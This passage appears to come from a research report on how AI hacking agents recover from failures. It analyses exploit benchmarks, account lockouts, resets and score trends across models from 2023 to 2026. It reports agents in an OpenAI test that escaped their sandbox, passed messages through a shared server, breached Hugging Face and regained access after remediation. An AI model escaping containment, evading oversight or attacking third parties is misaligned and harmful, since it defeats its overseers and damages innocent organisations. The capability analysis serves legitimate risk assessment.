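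GPT-4 doesn't seem to have revised its hypotheses much. It took an average of 21.3 actions without the descriptions and 24.3 with them, although searching for a flaw should take more work. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limited context window was partly responsible. They also found that the agent typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to try another type, even though it was instructed to try different approaches. The 7% figure therefore partly reflects an older model in a very simple scaffold committing to one type of attack too early.

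### Adding agents that try other routes

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested whether a better scaffold could reduce the gap. The scaffold divided the work among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explored the website, a manager chose which specialists to use, and six specialists carried out the attacks. If a specialist failed, the manager could backtrack, which the single agent had failed to do, by running the specialist again with more detailed instructions or sending a different one.

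The team of agents exploited 42% of 14 web vulnerabilities within five attempts without being given descriptions of them. A single GPT-4 agent exploited about half as many without descriptions and roughly 75% with them. The team therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the single agent's two results without using a new model.

Part of this improvement came from the documents each specialist had about its type of attack. Removing these documents cut the success rate of individual attempts by about half. Choosing specialists at random, without the planner and manager, cut it by a factor of 13. That factor is very uncertain, because the reported rates are consistent with 13 successes in 70 attempts with the full team and only one without the planner and manager. Still, the drop suggests that deciding what to try next mattered a lot.

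Zhu and colleagues did not report results for the full team with vulnerability descriptions. The team without descriptions and the single agent with them differ in both scaffold and information, so comparing them can't show how much a description would have helped the team.

### When a description doesn't help

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from many of the same researchers, tests agents on 40 critical web application flaws in both a zero-day and a one-day setting. Agents receive the public description of a flaw only in the one-day setting. The flaws were already public, so "zero-day" here means only that the evaluators withheld the description.

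The size of the gap is unclear because the reported figures conflict. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of up to 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, but its introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which describes a later agent, lists the original best rates as 10% and 12.5%. Depending on which figures are right, the descriptions either doubled the number of exploited flaws or added one.

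One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the descriptions than with them. According to its logs, it sometimes found flaws that were easier to exploit than the described ones. On a payroll application, for example, several of its attacks failed before it broke in through a different flaw in the login form. CVE-Bench counted this as a success because its grader checks whether the agent achieved one of eight outcomes, such as logging in as an administrator, regardless of which flaw it used.

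A description can therefore lower an agent's score by directing it to a difficult route when an easier one exists. AutoGPT may have explored more widely when it had no description to follow, so its negative gap doesn't mean that it adapted better to unknown flaws than to known ones.

The same benchmark includes a small example of recovery with a known flaw. AutoGPT first contacted the wrong network port, corrected the mistake after an error, and then successfully followed the description of the flaw. The agent adapted by fixing an ordinary technical error, which it would have had to do whether or not it knew about the flaw.

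CVE-Bench is now of limited use for testing the strongest models. *CyberEvolver* used a revised version because a later audit had found problems with the validity of the original evaluation. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench from its tests because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

### How much work a known flaw leaves

Exploiting a known flaw can require far more than following a description. Even in Fang and colleagues' experiment, one successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the website. More recent benchmarks make this easier to study by giving agents enough information that finding the flaw is only a small part of the task.

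*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each agent received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch, the code change that fixed it. The agent could use the patch to locate the flaw, but still had to write the exploit with V8's usual defences switched on. The benchmark records progress on a ladder of 16 capabilities, grouped into five levels. The table gives results for four of the nine models, using the best of three attempts per flaw.

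| Flaws, out of 41, on which the agent... | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| gained some control inside V8's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| got past that protected memory | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models could find the faulty code, so differences in search explain almost none of the variation in the last row. Most stalled when they had to turn a working trigger into something more useful. The weaker models stopped with widely varying amounts of budget left, which suggests that a larger budget alone would not have solved the problem.

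Some models may have needed prompting to continue. When Lee and Brumley added reminders to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 reached the third level on 22 flaws instead of 13. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs ended early because of technical failures. They report these results separately because the reminders also test how well a model follows instructions during a run.

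*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even more help. Each of its 898 tasks comes with a description and an input that triggers the flaw, which the agent has to develop into an attack that runs unauthorised code. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the maximum achievable score is unknown.

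Exploiting a known flaw can still require a lot of hypothesis testing. In one successful run, GPT-5.4 was told about a flaw in V8 from the start, but the supplied input crashed only a debugging version and produced a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out which property of the input mattered, built another input that exposed the flaw in the normal version, and eventually ran its own code.

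The researchers then switched the standard defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. This drop is a better indication of how well agents adapt than the gap in success rates between known and unknown flaws, because the flaw and the information about it stayed the same. But some attacks may be impossible with the defences on, and an unreliable agent would fail some reruns even if nothing had changed.

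In 90 runs, GPT-5.5 captured the flag through a different flaw from the one it was given, and Mythos Preview did so in 69. The agents had usually noticed a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit, but in a few runs they decided that the original was unusable and searched for a new one. Wang and colleagues exclude these runs from their main success count so that all agents are measured on the same flaws, but the runs are still impressive examples of error recovery.

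Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of the flaws that Opus 4.7 rejected may have been unexploitable, but Opus 4.6's higher score suggests that Opus 4.7 gave up too early on others.

### Remembering a flaw instead of finding one

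An agent may also have memorized a published flaw from its training data. Withholding the description then doesn't make the flaw unknown to the agent, and providing the description may lead the agent to recall a complete published exploit.

Memorization of flaws from training doesn't seem to explain much of Fang and colleagues' result. When given descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended and all four older ones. Without descriptions, it identified 55.6% of the newer flaws, compared with 33.3% overall. The 55.6% figure fits five of nine flaws better than any number out of 11, so the paper may have left out two. Either way, the agent was no better at identifying flaws that it could have seen in training.

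Memory is a more serious problem with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate steps, but Astra could average 100% only if it used each of the 41 flaws to run its own code in at least one of five attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. This kind of recovery would suit an intruder attacking outdated software, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether Astra can exploit the assigned flaw.

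OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra also discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% is weaker evidence that it had relied on memory than it seems, because the scores aren't directly comparable. The newer test gives no partial credit, requires attacks to work against official Chrome releases as well as V8, and includes some flaws that may not allow an agent to run its own code. The turn limit also affected the results. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

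The number of attempts may matter even more. With 20 flaws, the share exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had an independent 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. Attempts at the same flaw tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but much of the apparent drop could still come from how OpenAI calculated the two scores.

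Both versions also specify which flaw the agent should exploit, so comparing them can't show how well the model finds and exploits unknown flaws, though it may help show how much the model benefits from having seen a flaw in training.

### Real systems with no planted flaws

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that asks agents to achieve a specific result, such as reading protected data, on real phones, databases, browsers and other systems. Irregular specifies the system, the goal and the agent's starting position but does not supply a flaw, so the agent has to form its own hypotheses and find a route. The systems are up to date, which makes it harder to rely on published exploits.

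GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular estimated the difficulty of each challenge before running the models.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The first three difficulty levels didn't predict how well the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any elite challenges, but there were only seven. If Sol had been as likely to solve these as the hard ones, it would still have had a 27% chance of solving none. For Astra, the chance would have been about 3%, so its result is stronger evidence that the elite challenges were harder.

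Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities during the tests. One let it run code on a server through a widely used open-source database. Another let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. Astra also ran code through a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which would normally have contained the attack. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

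The zero-days show that Astra could find and exploit some flaws without a description. The overall score is harder to interpret because FrontierCyber also includes older software versions with published vulnerabilities, so some challenges can be solved with known flaws. Irregular labels these separately in the benchmark, but its report on Astra doesn't give separate results for them.

The score also doesn't show whether a failed agent missed the flaw or found it but couldn't write a working exploit. FrontierCyber's graders record this kind of partial progress, but Irregular's report on Astra omits it, as it does for CyScenarioBench.

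OpenAI's own experts saw a clearer example of adaptation when they asked Astra to attack a browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain built on flaws it had discovered. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra had presumably done most of its searching for flaws by then, so the 12 hours give a rough idea of how long adapting to a better-defended target can take. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the original attack Astra kept.

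### What a cleaner test would hold constant

To measure how much a vulnerability description contributes, an evaluator would have to test agents with and without it while keeping the flaws, software versions, defences, model, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and definition of success the same. Counting any successful attack, as CVE-Bench does, gives agents credit for switching to another flaw. Requiring the original flaw, as ExploitGym does, measures exploit development more precisely but does not capture that kind of recovery. Evaluators could report both measures.

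The evaluator could then add information one piece at a time, first the flaw's location, then its type, then a full description and finally an input that triggers it. Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5 on web applications showed that location can matter far more than the type of flaw. ExploitGym lets evaluators withhold each piece separately, although its main results use a single setting.

The flaws should be newer than the model's training data, and the agent shouldn't be able to look them up online. An expert should have exploited each one beforehand, so the evaluator knows success is possible. The 14 flaws in the experiment with teams of agents met the age and exploitability conditions. Ideally, the targets would be equally well documented, because an agent can struggle with an unfamiliar system even when it is looking in the right place, as PentestGPT v2 did with an undocumented protocol.

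Giving both agents the same total budget is also a problem, because the agent without a description has to use part of its budget to find the flaw. An evaluator could instead use Ji and colleagues' replay method to continue a run twice from the moment the agent identifies the flaw on its own, once with the description and once without, with the same remaining budget each time. If the agent did much better with the description, it must have needed more than the flaw's identity. This could help explain why GPT-4 failed to exploit four of the five flaws it identified in 2024.

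Adaptation itself is easier to test with a flaw the agent already knows how to exploit. After the agent succeeds, the evaluator could change the software version or switch on a defence that breaks the original attack but leaves another workable route. ExploitGym's reruns come close to this, but a better version would also repeat some tasks without changing the target. Comparing the two sets of reruns would show how much of the drop in success came from the new obstacle and how much from the agent's unreliability.

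## Failures that cannot be undone in a real intrusion

Evaluators can run the same attack many times because they can reset the target to its starting state, which erases the effects of earlier mistakes. An intruder can't reset a company's network, so if a failed step locks an account, crashes a server or alerts a defender, the agent has to continue under the changed conditions. Scores from resettable tests can therefore overstate how well an agent would do against a real target. The size of the overstatement depends on how much each failure sets the attack back and on how many other targets the attacker has.

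### What a reset hides

Many networks lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an agent that guesses carelessly can lose access to the account for a while, even if its next guess is correct. Crashing a service can do more harm to the attack, because the agent may have needed that service for later steps too.

Alarms are harder to deal with because the agent doesn't see them. The first sign of one may be that a password no longer works, or that someone has patched the flaw the agent was using. Every error therefore has an extra possible cause. In the login example, the password could be old, in the wrong format or blocked, but on a defended network it may also have been correct an hour earlier, before defenders changed it. Such changes also make the agent's notes out of date.

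### What free restarts are worth

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs. If the evaluator resets the target after each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

Now suppose that each failed run has a 50% chance of ending the whole operation, for instance because defenders find the intruder. (The 50% is invented, since nobody has published a measured figure.) The agent gets a second run only if the first fails and the operation continues, which happens 35% of the time. The chance of success within ten runs is then 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁹), or 46%. The first three runs already give 44%, so the other seven add only about two percentage points.

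| Chance that a failed run ends the operation (invented) | Agent that succeeds in 30% of runs | Agent that succeeds in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (free resets) | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% (one chance only) | 30% | 60% |

If an agent can restart after every failure, doubling its success rate per run from 30% to 60% hardly changes its overall chance of success. When half of all failures end the intrusion permanently, the same improvement raises that chance from 46% to 75%. Recovering from errors within a run therefore matters much more on a real network than a best-of-ten score would suggest. But if the agent improves by trying many more things, its failed runs may also be more likely to be detected.

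### Spending computing effort with and without resets

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, built this distinction into a method for assessing risk. They call an environment "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, and "non-stateful" if the attacker can restore it or has identical copies. For example, a login page that locks accounts is stateful, while a program that the attacker has downloaded and can study offline is non-stateful.

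The researchers considered five ways an attacker could use computing power to improve an agent without help from people or stronger models.

| Method | Environment with resets | Environment that keeps the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole attempt | Yes | No |
| Have the model rewrite its instructions after each failed attempt | Yes | No |
| Allow more rounds within one attempt | Yes | Yes, but the agent can't undo earlier steps |
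| Train the model on its own successful runs | Yes, beforehand | Yes, beforehand |
| Have the model redesign its own scaffold | Yes, beforehand | Yes, beforehand |

They tested the methods with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, mainly on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. With 20 rounds and one attempt per puzzle, the agent solved 58% on average. With eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, the score rose by more than 40%, to above 81%. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best. The largest gains depended on resets, because the two methods that need no preparation beyond another attempt cannot be used without them.

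The 40% gain is less dramatic than it sounds because it compares several attempts with one. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 58% chance of solving each puzzle would solve 82% of them with one retry. Real attempts at the same puzzle tend to fail together, so the agent needed more than one retry, but much of the gain still comes from retrying.

Allowing more rounds also helped, though with diminishing returns, because the agent often got stuck and spent the extra rounds repeating the same command.

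Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and its score on new puzzles rose. Training for twice as long raised its single-attempt score on the puzzles it had practised on, but made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. Variety helps an attacker who can reset freely, because only one attempt has to work, but an attacker with a single chance would prefer an agent that does the most reliable thing every time.

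The experiment had no stateful environment and approximated one by counting only the first attempt at each puzzle. Within that attempt, the agent could make any number of mistakes without locking an account or alerting anyone, so the result shows the effect of being unable to restart, but not the effect of damaging the target.

The division into two kinds of environment is also too simple. If a login page unlocks an account after half an hour, the attacker can keep guessing, but slowly. The paper classes the lockout example as stateful, yet it gives malware that guesses passwords for network services as an example of easy resets, even though that guessing could trigger the same lockouts. Many intrusions involve both kinds of environment. An attacker can also create resets by practising on a copy of the target. In 2026, a Chinese-speaking group tested attack code on its own copies of the products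 it was targeting.

Published safety tests often let a model restart a task without penalty. Besides the 12 attempts in OpenAI's tests, Wei and colleagues list 30 attempts per task in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing 30 attempts is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can ever do something, but it assumes that an attacker can fail 29 times without consequence.

### Lockouts and crashes on a company network

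Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on GOAD, the simulated company network of five machines, with account lockouts switched on, so mistakes had consequences. A planner running OpenAI's o1 kept a tree of tasks, and an executor running GPT-4o carried them out. In each of six two-hour runs, the agent took over at least one user account.

The agent handled lockouts sensibly. In one run, the planner divided its list of suspected usernames into smaller groups and spread the password guesses out between other tasks. When an account locked, the planner often added a task to retry it later. The executor kept no memory between tasks, so only the planner's tree recorded the lockout.

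But the instructions had told the agent to avoid lockouts and not to use a long list of common passwords against live logins. The agent could turn that warning into a plan, but its behaviour doesn't show that an agent would foresee the danger without being told.

About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid, but many of these errors probably never reached the target, so a defender would not have seen them. The agent used one network tool 244 times, and 47% of those commands failed, mostly because of mistakes in the command's options. A tool typically rejects such mistakes immediately, on the attacker's own machine.

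Failed attempts to crack passwords offline also waste only time. An attacker who has stolen the scrambled form of a password from a network can test guesses against it on another computer, where wrong guesses cannot lock an account or set off an alarm. The agent ran one password-cracking program 34 times and failed 32 times, mostly because it supplied the scrambled passwords in the wrong format. Thirty-two wrong guesses at one live login could have locked the account several times over. The number of errors in a log is therefore a poor measure of how much damage they would do, and an evaluator would need to separately count the errors that touched the target.

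Happe and Cito also warn that some exploits work only part of the time and can crash the target when they fail. A crash ends the current attack and may close later routes through the same machine. They give this as a reason to test on realistic networks, but they did not measure it.

In their follow-up report on how to replicate the study, Happe and Cito (2026) advise rebuilding the network after every run because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. They advise this even though installing the network takes two to three hours, longer than the run itself, which suggests that damage was common enough to matter. They also list attacks that professional testers judged to be one small change away from success, such as sending the right request to the wrong server. A reset removes the effects of the failed attempt, so the agent can try again with that change. On a live network, it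 could do so only if the first attempt hadn't crashed the server or alerted anyone.

### Keeping the target running

Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project at Stanford University, measured disruption directly. Ho gave four models 30 minutes each on a business website and on a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the service still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Availability is the share of these checks that the target passed.

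| Model | Website: flaws found | Website: availability | Plant: flaws found | Plant: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 65% | 8 of 10 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 100% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 100% | 1 of 10 | 100% |

Claude Haiku found the most flaws overall and was the only model that disrupted anything. If its run at the plant lasted the full 30 minutes, the plant was out of order or unsafe for about 25 of them. The logs record only one unsafe change to the plant's controls, so most of the failed checks may be due to a single action early in the run that nobody reversed.

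Agents can find flaws without disrupting the target, since GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found one more flaw than Haiku on the website and kept the site running throughout. But it also retrieved sensitive records 21,619 times, counting repeats, and that many requests might attract attention on a real site. Each model had only one run per target, so their ranking could easily change with another set of runs.

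Haiku could find eight of the ten flaws at the plant despite the disruption because the test had no defenders to respond. At a real plant, operators would probably have noticed the disruption within minutes and started looking for the cause.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, argue for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They had given Claude Code a set of security puzzles that people in an earlier study had struggled with, even with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. Claude Code solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and needed a person's help only when a program hung. Puzzles this easy can no longer distinguish strong agents from stronger ones, but Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with defenders are much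 more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### The next victim as a reset

An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they breach can get new attempts by switching targets, without resetting anything. If the agent with a 30% success rate gets one chance at each of ten similar companies, it has a 97% chance of breaching at least one, the same as its chance of success with ten resets of a single target. On average, it breaches three. Irreversible failures still happen, but each one loses the attacker only one target.

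AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an operation of this kind. A Russian-speaking individual or small group used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or roughly 15 a day. The attackers got in by trying common passwords on management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, and did not need to exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

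Inside the victims' networks, the attackers did much worse at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks. Their notes record repeated failures because the victims had patched a service or closed a port, or because a flaw didn't affect the version in use. For one victim, they concluded that the main systems were well protected and offered no way in. AWS found that the attackers could not debug a failed exploit or find a creative alternative when a standard method failed. When they met strong defences, they moved on to easier targets.

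People ran this operation with AI assistance, so it is weaker evidence of how an autonomous agent recovers than of how little recovery an attacker may need. When they were stuck inside a network, they used a second AI service for help. In one case, they gave it a complete map of the victim's systems, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the systems they hadn't yet reached. AWS doesn't report whether the plan worked. It also doesn't say how many organisations the attackers tried and failed to enter, so their success rate could have been very low.

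None of the failures AWS describes ended the campaign. The researchers discovered its methods because the attackers left their plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

However, moving to a new victim is only a partial reset, because a failure can expose something the attacker uses against every victim, such as a server address or an account with an AI company. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's account bans affected the attacks on every target at once. Moving on also doesn't suit an attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation, as a spy often does.

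Attackers can combine the two approaches by taking their biggest risks early. The Russian espionage operation that Irregular used as a scoring example begins with a fast, conspicuous phase, in which the attacker sends malware to many targets and immediately takes whatever it can reach. The attacker switches to stealthier tools and removes the first foothold only if a victim looks valuable. Losing a victim in the first phase does the attacker little harm, but by the second phase the attacker has a reason to be careful.

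Irregular's scoring scheme rates staying undetected separately from technical skill, but it doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. Two equally difficult steps therefore get the same score even if one allows a hundred attempts and the other only one.

### What earlier attempts leave behind

Lasting effects can also help an attacker. In the RAND tests, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This contaminates the evaluation, because the later model gets credit for the earlier one's work. It also means that a half-repaired system may be easier to attack than an untouched one.

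The same thing happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking security tests, including the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. They got out and looked for material that would help them solve their tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several failures that did not stop the agents.

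One of them came two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files from the internet to complete its task. It tried to get online through a shared server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet with the help of information posted there. OpenAI doesn't say whether the file from the failed attempt gave later agents the idea, but it did show that an agent could leave something where others might find it.

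On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that the agents were scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, and on 4 July their heavy traffic took it down. A reset would have hidden this kind of self-inflicted failure. The outage led to an investigation, and OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used.

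The setback lasted only a few days. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave messages, using folder names on another copy of the server. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent trying to reach the internet, but it got out through a different, previously unknown flaw.

The agents recovered, but they had help that an ordinary intruder wouldn't get. OpenAI didn't know the full extent of the problem when it restarted the tests, and the restart put new agents back inside the network. A company that discovers an intruder doesn't usually let it back in two days later. The episode is therefore better evidence that agents can find a second route than that they can recover after being removed from a network.

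At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Some attempts still failed. For example, one agent using GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read more of the system than its stolen credentials allowed, and Hugging Face's controls blocked it, but other agents had already obtained wider access. The agents shared passwords and methods on the message board, so they could all use what one of them had obtained, and a failed attempt wasted only one agent's effort. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated through the board.

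The victim's account is consistent with this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived test environments, and its log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. The agents' progress remained on the message board and on the systems they had compromised, so when an environment ended they could, in effect, restart without losing that progress. This is better for an attacker than a true reset. The disclosure doesn't divide the events into successes and failures, so the number of events measures the agents' activity but not how often they had to recover.

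Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, connected several of them and flagged the attack. The company closed the route the agents had used to get in, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place largely over a weekend, so a slow response may have given the agents extra time.

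Even then, traces the attack had left on OpenAI's side were still useful to other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found credential-signing material that earlier agents had left on the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's Astra. The agents used the material to create a new administrator credential and regain control, without having to repeat the original attack or recover from any of its failures. But their activity also set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its own tests with the Hugging Face intrusion, and by the next day OpenAI had begun shutting the operation down.

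## How recovery changed across models from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, a human tester had to type in GPT-4's commands and helped it past some of its errors. By December 2026, two OpenAI models could break into a hardened network without help. Scores on shorter tasks also rose steeply. According to AISI, the best models in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

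Agents have clearly become better at recovering from errors, because in 2023 they couldn't run the next command. How much of the rise in scores comes from recovery is much less clear, because scores also rise when agents make fewer errors, know more attacks or have more time.

Direct evidence that recovery improved would show a newer model getting past the same failure more often than an older one. Evaluators have published very little evidence of this kind for cyber attacks. Most of the evidence is final scores, which are more informative when the evaluator kept the scaffold and budget the same across models or measured progress within each run.

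### Newer models in the same scaffolds

Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the original PentestGPT with several generations of models, so differences in its results come mainly from the model.

| Model used in the original PentestGPT | XBOW (104 web challenges) | Practice machines (13) | GOAD (5 machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 53% | 8 | 1 |

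The first two rows give the best of three trials, while the paper labels the last two as averages, so the table may understate the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

The score on short web challenges nearly doubled, but on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, the agent compromised only one more machine. If the newer models had been much better at recovery, we would expect a larger gain on the longer attacks. The old scaffold may have limited them, though, because it condenses output to fit small context windows, and a model can't use details that the scaffold has removed.

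PentestGPT compromised 8 of 13 machines with GPT-4 in the 2023 study, and 5 of the same 13 with the newer GPT-4o in 2026. Human testers corrected some of PentestGPT's instructions in the 2023 study, which may explain part of the difference.

Newer models also reduced the differences between scaffolds. The five systems that Deng and colleagues tested solved between 27% and 39% of the XBOW challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank by a quarter, from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues divide each gap by the lowest score, which gives a larger drop, from 44% to 22.5%. Much of that drop comes from the rise in the lowest score.

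The reported gap on the 13 practice machines narrowed from two machines to one. That comparison excludes Cochise, a system specialised for company networks, which compromised four machines with either model. With all five systems included, the gap widened from two machines to four.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 11 points on average on XBOW, almost as much as the 12-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds with GPT-4o. PentestGPT, the worst of those scaffolds, gained 15 points, and VulnBot, the best, gained 6. Deng and colleagues argue that older scaffolds mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as small context windows and poor knowledge of security tools. If they are right, newer models now do some of the recovery that scaffolds used to do. But their failure labels combine all the models, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 forgot fewer passwords than GPT-4o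 or corrected more of its own commands.

### What extended reasoning added

Many recent models have a mode in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before acting. This could help them recover from errors, because diagnosing a failure, such as a rejected login, means comparing several possible causes.

Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 and four older systems on three models, with and without this mode. They report that it added 6 to 10 points on XBOW in every case, but their results show this for 14 of the 15 combinations of system and model. The exception was v2 with Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 3 points, from 76% to 79%.

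The best of the older systems solved 61% of the challenges with reasoning, while v2 solved at least 76% without it. Better tools may explain part of v2's lead.

The gains were proportionally larger on longer attacks. Across all 15 combinations, reasoning raised the number of machines compromised on GOAD from 22 to 29 (32%), compared with a 14% gain on XBOW. This pattern could come from better recovery, since a longer attack contains more errors to recover from, or from getting more steps right the first time, since that advantage also compounds over a long attack. Seven extra machines are very little evidence for either explanation.

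### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI measures long attacks in more detail by counting the steps an agent completes. Its range The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a company network. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on it and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs.

Most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from three runs that got past whatever was stopping the others and continued to the end. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. Its other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average.

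These results look more like the effect of a few difficult steps than of a steady risk of failure at each step. If agents do the steps in order and each step is equally likely to stop them, an agent that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its runs. It would have only a 9% chance of finishing none out of ten, which was Opus 4.6's result. A general improvement in recovery should also have taken Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs further. Getting past one particular obstacle may have required persistence or, just as plausibly, a technique that Opus 4.6 lacked.

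A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between the earlier and later versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If they were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time.

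The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the 7-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. AISI had found that the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer one got past that point, but AISI reports only that it finished, so it isn't clear whether it repaired a failed attack, found another route or made the right choice the first time.

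In both ranges, the agent starts with access to a small, weakly defended network, no defender responds, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The agent can retry a failed step as often as its budget allows, so persistence helps more in these tests than it would on a real network.

### Longer tasks

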